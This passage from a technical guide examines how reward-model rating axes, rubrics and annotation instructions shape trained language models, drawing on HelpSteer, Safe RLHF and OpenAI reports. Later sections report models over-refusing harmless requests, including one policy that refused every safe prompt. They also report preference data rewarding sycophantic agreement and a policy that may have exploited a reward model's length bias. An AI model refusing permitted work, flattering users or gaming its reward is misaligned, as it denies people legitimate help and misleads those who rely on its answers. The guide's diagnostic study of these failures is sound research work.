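If the vendor determined the pattern, the labels in HelpSteer2-Preference should cluster near −2 and 2, because Scale AI's raters produced them too. If ShareGPT prompts led to slight preferences, the code labels should cluster near 0. A combination of causes could still explain the labels. Scale AI may have changed how it trained raters between the two projects, or two programs may differ more clearly than two essays, even for simple requests. The models that wrote the responses also changed between the projects.

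Translated's raters gave labels in a narrower range, which lowers kappa by itself, so their lower kappa doesn't show that they were less careful. The mean squared difference between two raters' labels was about 0.9 in both the general and the multilingual data, by the same rough calculation as for coherence.

A shared sample would have helped to separate the explanations. Both vendors' raters could have judged the same few hundred English pairs, since NVIDIA already required multilingual raters to write their justifications in English. If Translated's raters still gave weaker preferences, the cause would be the raters or their training, and NVIDIA could retrain them or adjust their strength labels before using the labels in the loss. If the two groups gave similar labels, the prompts or responses would be the more likely cause, and NVIDIA should leave the slight preferences unchanged. A team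 with several vendors should include a shared sample in the pilot and repeat it during collection, because raters' use of a scale can drift.

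## Deciding how many axes to rate and how to combine them

In a pilot, raters may agree well about correctness but poorly about complexity. Before rewriting the complexity scale, the team should ask whether it needs a complexity score. Every extra axis takes raters' time, and the team later has to decide how much weight to give it.

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues asked NVIDIA's raters to give each response five scores, a safety verdict and a confidence rating for correctness, and to consider seven checkboxes for specific faults. That makes 14 entries per response and 28 per pair. Raters then chose the better response and explained why. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues describe collecting only a preference strength rating and a justification of 10 to 50 words for each pair, although the guidelines still link strength to helpfulness scores.

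### What extra axes make possible

Separate scores help a team find out what is wrong with a model. Suppose a new version of an assistant loses 60% of comparisons with the old one. Axis scores might show that correctness hasn't changed but verbosity has risen from 2.0 to 3.1, so the team knows to look at length first. Written justifications can provide some of this information, but raters usually mention only what struck them, whereas with axes they have to consider the same qualities every time.

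Axes also let developers adjust a model's behaviour after training. The first HelpSteer dataset was made for SteerLM, a method that doesn't use a reward model in its final step. Developers label a large set of responses with predicted scores, train the language model to write a response given its prompt and scores, and then ask for the scores they want. When Wang and colleagues asked such a model for more verbosity, its average response grew from 422 to 1,125 characters. Asking for more complexity had a much smaller effect, raising the reading level from 8.5 to 9.1 school grades.

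The team could even change the scores it requested from the model. With the first dataset, it asked for a 4 on both verbosity and complexity. The responses in the second dataset were about three times as long, and Wang and colleagues found that asking for a 2 on both worked better.

The third benefit is that a model might learn to tell length from quality. A reward model trained only on choices may learn to reward length, as the one in *AlpacaFarm* did. Wang and colleagues argue that a model also trained to predict verbosity can avoid this. That is plausible, but they didn't train the same model with and without the verbosity scores to compare how strongly each preferred long responses.

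Later results show that a single rating can lead to a strong length bias, but doesn't always. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English part of HelpSteer3-Preference and another on the multilingual part, both with only strength ratings. They tested both on RM-Bench, which pairs better and worse responses and varies their length. When both responses were concise, the English model scored the better one higher 84.6% of the time, but this fell to 59.8% when the worse response was longer. The multilingual model's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Since neither model was trained on verbosity scores, the difference must come from something else in the data, and a team worried about length bias should look for other causes in its data too.

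### What they cost

The most obvious drawback of rating more axes is the extra time. Suppose a team can pay for 60,000 minutes of rating and wants three raters per item. The times and the share of false premises in this example are assumptions.

| Design | Minutes per rater and pair | Pairs | Averaged axis scores | Pairs with a false premise, if 2% of prompts have one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison only | 4 | 5,000 | 0 | 100 |
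| Five axes for both responses | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 40 |
| Comparison for every pair, five axes for some | 4 or 10 | 4,000 + 400 | 4,000 | 88 |

Rating five axes produces far more scores but covers only two fifths as many prompts. The smaller number of prompts matters most for conditional rules, because scoring the same response on five qualities doesn't add examples of the condition.

The third design is a compromise in which the team uses 48,000 minutes for comparisons and 12,000 for scoring another 400 pairs in detail, with raters choosing a winner for those pairs too. The 400 pairs are enough to see which qualities tend to decide the choice, but not to train a good model to predict each quality. A team that wants to adjust verbosity later needs to score more pairs in detail.

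Writing a justification also takes time. In the experiment by Li and colleagues described above, asking for an explanation roughly doubled the time raters needed. Replacing four axes with a sentence or two may therefore save less time than it seems to.

Covering more prompts isn't always the best use of the money either. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on several datasets and tested each resulting model on RewardBench.

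| Training data | Size | Axes | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | About 10,000 pairs | Five | 88.8 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | More than 160,000 comparisons | None | 73.9 |
| HelpSteer | About 37,000 responses | Five | 66.1 |

HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 used the same five axes, but their results differed by more than 22 points. HelpSteer2 had at least three raters per response instead of one, and its responses came from stronger and more varied models. The comparison doesn't separate these causes, but it suggests that a team should pay for repeated ratings and good responses before a fourth or fifth axis.

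Raters also get tired. After reading two long answers and checking their facts, a rater may give the last few scores with little thought. The team can't see this from the scores alone, but it can check by varying the order of the axes between raters. If raters agree less on an axis when it comes last, fatigue is probably the cause.

### The halo effect

A rater asked for five scores may not make five separate judgements. If she likes a response overall, she may score it higher on every quality, even those on which it is mediocre. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of qualities such as physique, intelligence and leadership correlated more strongly than he thought the qualities themselves could.

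A correlation between two axes doesn't prove a halo effect, since a response with false information really is less helpful. But the HelpSteer2 figures contain a clue. After filtering, both helpfulness and correctness had a kappa of about 0.79. If kappa is taken as the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of three is

3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92

Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.943 between the average ratings on the two axes. If the axes measured exactly the same thing and each rater's errors on one were unrelated to her errors on the other, those errors would limit the correlation to about 0.92. This rough calculation suggests that a rater who scored one quality too high tended to score the other too high as well.

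Some correlation between axes is harmless. A rater who overlooks a false claim will score the response too high for correctness and, reasonably, for helpfulness too. A halo effect would produce the same correlation. To tell the two apart, a team needs different raters for each axis, such as one group that scores 200 responses only for correctness and another that scores the same responses only for helpfulness. If the two groups' scores correlate much less than scores from raters who judge both axes, even after allowing for ordinary rating error, one judgement is affecting the other.

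Halo effects are easier to prevent than to remove. The surest method is to divide the axes between raters, but this takes more reading time because each rater reads the response to give only one or two scores. Asking about observable faults before the overall verdict also helps. NVIDIA put helpfulness first in its list and described it as an "overall quality rating", so raters may have formed a general opinion before they considered the other axes.

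### Whether HelpSteer2's axes add information

The correlations with helpfulness give a first idea of which axes are worth having.

| Axis | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.635 | 0.498 |
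| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.256 | 0.060 |

(The means and standard deviations are for HelpSteer2.)

Correctness scores nearly duplicate helpfulness scores. Based on the two standard deviations and the correlation, the difference between a response's two scores has a standard deviation of only 0.43 points, so gaps of a full point are probably uncommon. Correctness therefore adds little when ranking responses, though it may still be useful in the few cases where the two scores differ, such as when a response is fully correct but doesn't help the user.

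Wang and colleagues used only the helpfulness scores to choose the winner of each pair, then trained a policy on the pairs with DPO. The policy's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 0.603 to 0.632. They attribute the rise to the high correlation between helpfulness and correctness, since the more helpful response was usually also the more correct one.

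Coherence has the opposite problem, because most responses scored close to the top. Its correlation with helpfulness fell between the two datasets as the models got better at writing clearly. Readers still care about clarity, so the axis would matter again if a later model started to ramble. A team could replace the five levels with one tick box for incoherent responses.

Verbosity's correlation with helpfulness is only 0.06, so verbosity is almost useless for predicting helpfulness, and the helpfulness score can't replace a verbosity rating. A team that wants to control length needs to measure it separately. The correlation can also be near zero when length matters a great deal, for example if the shortest and longest responses are both unhelpful and those in between are good. Before dropping an axis with a correlation this low, a team should plot the average helpfulness at each of its levels.

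An axis's correlation with helpfulness also doesn't show how much that axis adds to the others. For the first dataset, Wang and colleagues used the four specific axes together to predict helpfulness and explained 73.0% of its variance. Correctness alone explains 72.7%, the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness, so the other three axes together added only about 0.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues describe the four-axis result as a comprehensive account of what makes responses helpful, and each axis made a statistically significant contribution, but with 37,000 responses even a tiny contribution is significant.

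Helpfulness is the outcome in these calculations, so they can show that a team doesn't need coherence and complexity scores to predict its raters' helpfulness ratings, but not whether it needs those scores for another purpose.

### Training on one axis or all five

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained one regression model on all five scores and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model did slightly better on RewardBench.

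| Trained on | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| All five axes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Difference | 0.6 | 2.2 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The overall score is the average of the four categories, and the differences in the last three add up to zero, so the entire lead comes from Chat. Chat has 358 pairs, so the 2.2% difference there is eight pairs, which is too few to decide how to design a rubric. But the model trained on all five axes got six more pairs right in Chat-Hard, the category closest to the task NVIDIA collected its data for.

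Both models also learned from the same raters, who had scored all five axes. Considering correctness, coherence and length may have made them score helpfulness more carefully. If NVIDIA had asked only for helpfulness, those scores might have been worse, or they might have been better because raters would have had more time for them. The experiment shows that a developer can ignore the other four scores during training without much loss on this benchmark, but it didn't test whether raters can skip them.

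RewardBench tests only whether a model can pick the better of two responses. A model that outputs one number can do that as well as a model that outputs five, but one number can't show a developer that a response is correct and too long. Wang and colleagues mention this advantage of the five-axis model, but they still preferred the simpler one for their later experiments, partly because it avoids conflicts between objectives and needs no formula for combining the scores.

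The first HelpSteer paper seems to support keeping every axis. Wang and colleagues trained SteerLM models, removing one axis at a time. MT Bench is a set of questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

| Axis removed | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | Reading grade | Characters per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 0.561 | 8.7 | 1,193 |
| Helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.575 | 8.6 | 1,086 |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 9.0 | 1,175 |
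| Coherence | 7.13 | 0.538 | 8.3 | 1,170 |
| Complexity | 7.12 | 0.537 | 8.0 | 1,143 |
| Verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 8.3 | 1,022 |

Removing any axis lowered the MT Bench score, and removing correctness lowered it most. The style axes also worked as intended, since removing complexity reduced the reading grade most and removing verbosity reduced the length most.

The results for truthfulness are less convincing. TruthfulQA scores fell more when the team removed coherence, complexity or verbosity than when it removed correctness. If the correctness scores made the model more truthful, removing them should have caused the largest drop. The table has one trained model per row, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The effect of an extra axis also depends on the training method. A SteerLM model takes the scores as part of its input, so an extra axis gives it more information about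 every response it learns from, whereas a reward model has to predict the scores, so an extra axis gives it another task. The results of the two NVIDIA experiments can therefore both be correct.

### Three earlier designs that split the judgement

In 2022 and 2023, researchers tried other ways of splitting up a rating, using models much weaker than current ones. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but the designs are still useful.

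*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, which had 23 rules, such as not giving medical advice and not pretending to be human. Scoring every response against all 23 would have been exhausting, so the team gave each participant one rule. The participant tried to make Sparrow break that rule and then judged whether it had. In separate conversations, people chose the best of several responses. The team trained one reward model on the choices and another on the rule judgements, and used both to train the chatbot. Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

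This design keeps the detail of 23 axes and gives each rater an easy question. It also produces examples where the rule matters, because people look for them. But the team doesn't learn from any one conversation how the response did on the other 22 rules.

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) divides feedback by part of the response as well as by quality. Raters checked long answers to factual questions and marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, sentences with false or unverifiable claims, and information missing from the answer as a whole. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error, so a false sentence lowered the reward for that sentence but not for the rest of the answer.

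Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, as long as comparing four answers to the same question. But raters agreed more about each kind of error than about which answer was better, which the researchers attributed to more concrete definitions. The policy trained on the detailed labels also made fewer errors than one trained on the comparisons. The team could change the first policy's behaviour by weighting its three rewards differently, and giving relevance more weight made the answers shorter.

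*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University, 2023) separated only two qualities. Raters chose the more helpful response without considering safety, then the less harmful one without considering helpfulness. They agreed on 69% of the helpfulness choices and 67% of the safety choices, compared with 62% when they had to make one choice that covered both. Agreement is harder on a combined choice because, when a prompt asks for dangerous information, two raters can agree that Response A is more informative and Response B is safer, and still disagree about which is better overall.

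With separate labels, the team rather than the raters has to settle that last disagreement, by deciding how much harm to accept. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then looked for the most helpful policy whose average cost stayed below a limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts had fallen from about 53% to about 2.5%. Between rounds, they also collected new data and tried to provoke harmful responses, so splitting the label can explain only part of this improvement.

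NVIDIA's later projects went from five scores to five scores and a comparison, and then to the single strength rating in HelpSteer3-Preference. Developers have also given much of the detailed checking to AI graders, for which an additional question costs little. Commercial vendors still offer both overall preferences and separate scores. The documentation of Scale AI, which supplied most of NVIDIA's raters, describes tasks with an overall preference, a justification and scores for each response on qualities that the customer can choose. Its examples include both truthfulness and factuality, and a team that used both would have to explain to raters how they differ.

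### Weighted sums

To train a policy on several axes, a team usually needs to turn them into one reward. The most common way is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + ... + wₙ × scoreₙ

NVIDIA computed the RewardBench score of its 70-billion-parameter model with the five weights in the first row of the table. Suppose a user asks what gravity is. Response A explains in plain words that it is a force that pulls things together. Response B describes the curvature of spacetime, and raters find it equally correct but a little less helpful. Response C is as plain as A but so short that it leaves the user with questions.

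| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.4 | |
| Response A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7.35 |
| Response B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7.80 |
| Response C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7.50 |

Response A is the most helpful but ranks last. B loses 0.65 for helpfulness but gains 2 × 0.55 = 1.10 for its harder vocabulary, and C gains 0.80 by being shorter. The raters only described how difficult and how long the answers were. The weights reward difficult and very short answers, even though the raters never said these were better.

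Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA chose these weights by searching for the combination that scored best on RewardBench. The weights therefore reflect what helped on that benchmark with that model, not a desire for complicated answers, and the benchmark score is partly a result of the search. For their larger model, the search gave a weight of 0.30 for helpfulness and 0.47 for complexity, so one point of complexity added more to the combined score than one and a half points of helpfulness.

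The team used only the first three weights to train its policies, both for reinforcement learning and for a repeated form of DPO. With those weights, A gets 7.60 and B and C get 6.95, so the most helpful answer scores highest. But the first three weights also came from the benchmark. A team that copied all five into its own training would reward hard vocabulary on every prompt.

Weights are also hard to interpret when two axes are highly correlated. Helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.943, so moving some weight from one to the other hardly changes the ranking of most responses. The search may therefore settle on quite different values without a good reason, and a weight of 0.8 for correctness and 0.65 for helpfulness doesn't show that correctness matters more. Together, these weights count the quality the two axes share about twice.

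Giving correctness a large weight doesn't ensure a more truthful policy either. Correctness had the largest of the three weights in NVIDIA's reinforcement learning, but the policy's TruthfulQA score fell from 0.603 to 0.563. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts included too few multiple-choice questions, the format of the test.

A linear formula suits qualities where more is always better, but not verbosity, where the best value is usually somewhere in the middle. A negative weight always gives the shortest answer the highest reward for length, and a positive weight gives it to the longest. A team that wants a verbosity of 2 can subtract a penalty for the distance from 2, such as 0.2 × (verbosity − 2)². An answer with a 0 or a 4 then loses 0.8 points, an answer with a 1 or a 3 loses 0.2, and Response C drops below A. Some prompts need a different target, such as 0 when the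 user asks for one word.

### Thresholds

In a weighted sum, a high rating on one axis can make up for a low rating on another. Under NVIDIA's five weights, an answer rated 2 for correctness, which may contain hallucinations, can get a higher total score than an answer rated 3.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response D | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 7.15 |
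| Response E | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5.90 |

A threshold prevents this. The team could reject every response rated below 3 for correctness and rank the rest by helpfulness. This works well for choosing fine-tuning examples, where the team doesn't need to keep every response.

The disadvantage of a threshold is that a tiny difference in score can change the outcome near the threshold but has no effect elsewhere. A reward model might predict 2.98 for one response and 3.02 for another, and the team would reject the first although the model can't reliably tell them apart. If the team uses the threshold in reinforcement learning, all rejected responses may also get the same reward, so the policy doesn't learn that some were nearly good enough.

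The limit in *Safe RLHF* is softer, because it applies to the average harm over many responses. Training maximises helpfulness minus λ times harm, and λ rises when the average harm is above the limit and falls when it is below. The team therefore chooses the limit rather than the weight. Dai and colleagues also tried fixed weights. Very low or very high weights sacrificed one quality for the other, and those in between still did less well than the adjustable weight. But the average can stay below the limit even when a few responses are very harmful, so this kind of limit doesn't replace a check for the worst cases.

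### Strict ordering

A strict order of axes is harder to apply to a reward model's scores than to raters' whole numbers. The model predicts decimals, so two responses almost never tie on the first axis, and the lower axes almost never affect the result. A response that scored 3.91 for correctness would beat one that scored 3.90, no matter how much less helpful it was.

Fixing this by counting small differences as ties can produce circular preferences. Suppose correctness comes first, correctness differences of less than 0.5 count as ties, and helpfulness breaks those ties.

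| Response | Correctness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3.0 | 4 |
| Y | 3.4 | 3 |
| Z | 3.8 | 2 |

Suppose annotators choose the more correct of two responses, but choose the more helpful one when the correctness scores are close. Response X could then beat Y, and Y beat Z, on helpfulness, while Z beats X on correctness. No single reward can express these three preferences, because X would need a higher reward than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X.

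Rounding the correctness scores before comparing them avoids the circle. X and Y both round to 3 and Z rounds to 4, so the ranking is Z, X, Y. But rounding creates another sharp boundary at 3.5. A team that wants a strict order of priority among axes is usually better off having raters apply it when they choose between responses. The reward model then learns one score from their choices, though that score will reflect the priority as a strong tendency more than a rule.

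### Learned weights

A team that has both axis scores and overall choices can work out the weights from the choices. It extends the Bradley-Terry formula so that the difference in reward comes from the differences on each axis:

P(raters choose A over B) = σ(w₁ × difference₁ + ... + wₙ × differenceₙ)

Suppose that when two responses differ only by one point of helpfulness, raters choose the more helpful one 73% of the time. The weight for helpfulness is then log(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. If raters are evenly split when responses differ only by one point of complexity, the weight for complexity is log(0.5 / 0.5), which is 0. With these weights, Response A correctly scores higher than Response B.

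The 400 pairs in the mixed budget above would be enough for a first estimate. The team should fit the weights on some of the pairs and test them on the others, and the people who score the axes should not also choose the winners. The learned weights may still not match what the team wants. If difficult vocabulary impresses raters, for example, complexity will get a positive weight, and the team has to decide whether to keep it.

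The best weights may depend on the prompt. If a scientist and a child both ask about gravity, complexity should count differently for each. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model with a small extra network that sets the weights based on the prompt. It did well on RewardBench in 2024, scoring 90.8 in the comparison Wang and colleagues published. Because the weights vary, a team can't read the trade-offs from a short list of numbers and has to try many prompts to find out what the model rewards.

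### Tests for keeping, merging or dropping an axis

A team can run most of these tests on its pilot data. No published experiment has tested them as a set.

1. Name a decision that the score could change, such as which responses to keep for fine-tuning or how long the assistant's answers should be. If nobody can name one, drop the axis.
2. Look for a cheaper measure, such as a word count or a tick box for a rare fault.
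3. Check the unfiltered agreement and the spread of the scores. If raters disagree although the responses vary, rewrite the levels and test again. If nearly all responses get the same score, add some bad ones to the sample before judging the axis.
4. Collect responses whose scores on two similar axes differ by at least a point, and ask new raters whether the difference is real. If they mostly can't see it, merge the axes.
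5. Predict the overall choice with and without the axis, using pairs that didn't help to set the weights. If the prediction gets no better, the axis isn't needed for ranking.
6. Compare designs that cost the same. Train one reward model on the detailed ratings and another on the larger number of simple comparisons that the same rater time would buy.

The fifth test applies only to ranking, so verbosity could fail it and still be the axis a team most needs for adjusting its model. The sixth test is the most informative and the most expensive. NVIDIA's comparison of one axis with five doesn't replace it, because the data for both models came from the same responses and the same rater time.

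For the five axes in HelpSteer2, the published figures suggest the following choices.

| Axis | For training a reward model to rank responses | When to keep a separate score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Keep, as a score or as a comparison | Always, unless comparisons replace it |
| Correctness | Merge with helpfulness, and say in the instructions that false information lowers the score | The team filters out false responses or wants to know why helpfulness fell |
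| Coherence | Replace with a tick box | The model still often writes unclearly |
| Complexity | Drop | The assistant has to suit readers with different levels of education |
| Verbosity | Drop, but test the reward model for length bias | The team wants to set the length relative to what the user asked |

These choices can go out of date when the responses change. Between the two HelpSteer datasets, correctness became more correlated with helpfulness and coherence became less correlated with it, partly because the newer models wrote more clearly. A team that drops an axis should keep the descriptions of its rating levels and score a small sample on it whenever the team starts collecting responses from a new model.

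## Checking what the trained model learned from the instructions

Even if a team chooses its axes well, writes clear levels and gets good agreement between raters, the trained model may not behave as the team wanted. Published evidence on how much the wording of instructions affects a model's behaviour varies in strength. Some is testimony from developers about what they think caused a behaviour. Some is correlational, from researchers who look for qualities that raters' preferred responses share. The strongest evidence would come from a controlled comparison, in which researchers change only the instructions and measure the difference in the trained model.

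### What OpenAI reported about unclear instructions

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that its models sometimes misbehaved after RLHF, and that this can happen when "instructions to labelers were underspecified". A model might respond to a dangerous request with advice on committing crimes. It might also refuse a harmless request or hedge too much in answering it. For example, when a user asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version of GPT-4 replied that it was programmed not to help people obtain illegal or harmful products. A later version suggested discount shops and duty-free purchases.

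OpenAI didn't say which instructions had been unclear, or connect the reply about cigarettes to any of them. It addressed the problem by adding training prompts and demonstrations and using GPT-4 itself to grade answers during training, not by rewriting the instructions. So the later version's better behaviour doesn't show that unclear instructions caused the earlier behaviour.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) give a more specific example from OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. When ranking responses to requests about self-harm, some raters favoured those that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. These raters probably thought they were choosing the most helpful response. Ouyang and colleagues had already warned that raters' cultural background and personal history could affect such judgements. An instruction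 to check whether a phone number works where the user lives might have prevented the mistake.

The example shows that raters can fill a gap in the instructions with their own assumptions. Mu and colleagues don't report how many raters did this, what their instructions said or whether a model trained on the rankings gave the US number to users outside the US.

### A missing instruction and a model that refused everything

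Mu and colleagues describe another case in enough detail to trace it from the instructions to the model. OpenAI wanted a model that refused dangerous requests but answered safe ones on sensitive subjects, such as a request to classify a hateful text. Its raters had worked on similar prompts for several months. For each prompt, they generated four responses and scored them from 1 to 7. OpenAI told them to collect diverse responses, but didn't specify how many of the safe prompts should have a refusal among their four responses.

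The dataset had 2,679 prompts that the model should firmly refuse and 2,679 safe prompts, but only a third of the safe prompts got a refusal with a low score. Examples of good refusals therefore outnumbered examples of bad refusals by three to one. If each of these refusals appears in one comparison, and the reward model can't tell safe prompts from dangerous ones, refusals win three comparisons out of four. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry score for a refusal is then higher than the score for an answer by log(3), or about 1.1.

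OpenAI's reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers on safe prompts. During reinforcement learning, the policy learned to refuse every safe prompt in the team's evaluation. It also got a perfect safety score, since a model that refuses everything produces nothing dangerous. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

To fix this, the team replaced one of the weaker responses to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. A model trained on the corrected data no longer refused everything. In a human evaluation, it answered 84.7% of safe prompts, compared with 98.1% for a model trained without safety data.

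This is good evidence that the mix of responses in the data caused the refusals, because the behaviour changed when the team changed the mix. It is weaker evidence about the instructions, because the team corrected the data directly and didn't test whether a clearer instruction would have led raters to collect the missing refusals, although it probably would have.

The missing instruction was also about how to collect responses, not how to judge them. Even if raters had scored every response correctly and agreed perfectly, the model would still have refused everything. A team should check its instructions for collecting responses as carefully as its rubric. Mu and colleagues reviewed a sample of labels every week to look for gaps in the instructions, and had to keep explaining what they meant by "diverse", but they found this problem only after training the policy.

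### What preference datasets reward

Developers can't always say what their raters rewarded, but researchers can look for patterns in their choices. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, by analysing the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 data. They used a language model to label features of the responses, such as whether they were truthful or matched the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices, holding the other features constant.

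Whether a response matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters chose. Truthful responses were also more likely to win. Anthropic had largely let its workers decide what "helpful" meant, so a worker could prefer an agreeable answer without breaking any instruction. The open instructions may have allowed sycophancy, but the study can't show this because it had no comparison group whose instructions warned against flattery.

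*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reexamines Anthropic's data and two other datasets, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena. Its grader accounts for whether the user's claim is valid, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. On average, the preferred responses were somewhat more validating than the rejected ones, but many pairs showed no difference, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The study also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more sycophancy in preferred than in rejected responses across four datasets.

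The size of the effect varied between datasets. The study lists the annotation protocol among the factors that affect it, along with the validity of the claim, the user's openness and the subject. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, their raters and the models that wrote the responses. If one dataset rewards agreement more than another, its instructions may be the reason, or its users may have stated more opinions for a model to agree with.

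In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had a language model check which of 24 factors from Sharma and colleagues' study appeared in raters' written justifications. Only 1.4% of the justifications discussed agreement with the user or a match with the user's writing style, and 5.9% discussed stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humour. The team took this as a sign that its guidelines had kept raters focused on substance.

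That conclusion is too strong. Sharma and colleagues measured which responses raters chose, while NVIDIA measured the reasons raters gave. A rater who likes an answer because it confirms her own opinion will probably describe it as accurate or well argued. NVIDIA could have tested its claim by running Sharma and colleagues' regression on its raters' choices, preferably on prompts where users state an opinion.

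### Giving the same raters more help

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a controlled comparison. Raters at Skywork AI checked preference pairs from existing datasets under three conditions. For each condition, the team added the checked pairs to the same starting data, trained a reward model on the combined set, and averaged its scores on several benchmarks.

| What raters had | Average score | Gain |
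|---|---|---|
| (Starting data only) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with five attributes for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models as tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The five attributes were the type of task, how objective the preference was, how controversial it was, the qualities users would want in a response, and a guideline for judging that pair. A language model wrote all of them.

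The attributes added 0.7 points to the gain from bare conversations, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the guidelines, because raters received the other four attributes too. Knowing the type of task or the desired qualities might have helped just as much. The difference is also only slightly larger than the noise. Each condition used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment.

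The same raters worked under all three conditions, which rules out differences between groups of raters. But raters who had seen the attributes first may have kept thinking about them when they later judged bare conversations. Each guideline was also written for a single pair, unlike most of those discussed above, so a general rubric for thousands of prompts could have a larger or smaller effect.

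The full protocol added another 2.1 points, which is harder to explain by differences between the sets. But this condition also combined several changes, requiring raters to follow written rules for different types of task, check facts with a search engine and have a language model run code to see whether it worked. The result suggests that a team should give raters the means to follow its instructions, since a rule that false claims lose points has little effect if raters can't find out which claims are false.

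Average benchmark scores also don't show what the reward models learned from any one guideline. A model could raise its average by getting better at judging code without learning anything about expressing uncertainty. To test whether a model learned a particular instruction, a team needs examples where the correct judgment depends on that instruction.

### A policy that wrote longer answers

NVIDIA's guidelines for its preference data told raters to penalise unnecessary verbosity and irrelevant extra information, and to choose the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. The instruction on length appears to have failed, because the best policy that Wang and colleagues trained wrote answers 27% longer than those of the Llama model they started from.

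Besides DPO, the team used two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO (which OpenAI had used for InstructGPT) and the simpler REINFORCE.

| Training method | Reward model | Average characters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting model) | | 1,729 | |
| DPO | None | 1,502 | −13% |
| PPO | Older model, trained on HelpSteer2 scores | 1,506 | −13% |
| PPO | New model, trained on scores and preferences | 1,843 | +7% |
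| REINFORCE | New model, trained on scores and preferences | 2,200 | +27% |

Wang and colleagues argue that the extra text was useful. They point to AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. The REINFORCE policy scored 57.6 and the starting model scored 38.1. One of their examples also supports the claim. When asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", the starting model answered two, while the REINFORCE policy listed all ten letters and correctly counted three.

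The benchmark is weaker evidence than it may seem. Its correction removes an average bias for length, but doesn't test whether users needed the additional text. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, and Wang and colleagues warn that it may not be good enough to evaluate answers from models this strong. They didn't have people rate the longer answers for unnecessary content.

If some of the text was unnecessary, NVIDIA's guidelines may have contributed to it. They rank completeness above avoiding verbosity, so a response with more information can win before annotators consider length. The same heading that covers verbosity also includes a preference for answers made clearer by an explanation or introduction. In NVIDIA's example of a slight preference, the winning description of photosynthesis is about twice as long as the losing one, and the justification cites its formatting and additional facts as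 strengths.

The raters' justifications fit this explanation. In a language model's analysis, 63.7% of them discussed how informative a response was and 19.7% discussed how concise or focused it was. These figures suggest that raters thought about information much more often than about brevity, though they don't show whether raters preferred more or less of either.

The reward model may also have learned to favour an elaborate style. Liu and colleagues at Skywork tested NVIDIA's model on RM-Bench, where it chose the better response in 92.2% of the easy pairs but only 47.8% of the hard ones, in which style favours the worse response. Guessing would give 50%. RM-Bench varies formatting as well as length, so the result doesn't reflect length alone. Other reward models of the time had the same weakness, and one of Skywork's earlier models scored 42.1% on the hard pairs, so the wording of NVIDIA's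 instructions is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The training algorithm mattered too. PPO and REINFORCE used the same reward model, but the model trained with REINFORCE achieved much higher rewards and produced longer answers. This could have happened because the reward model gave slightly too much credit for length and REINFORCE was better at exploiting it, or because longer answers really were better.

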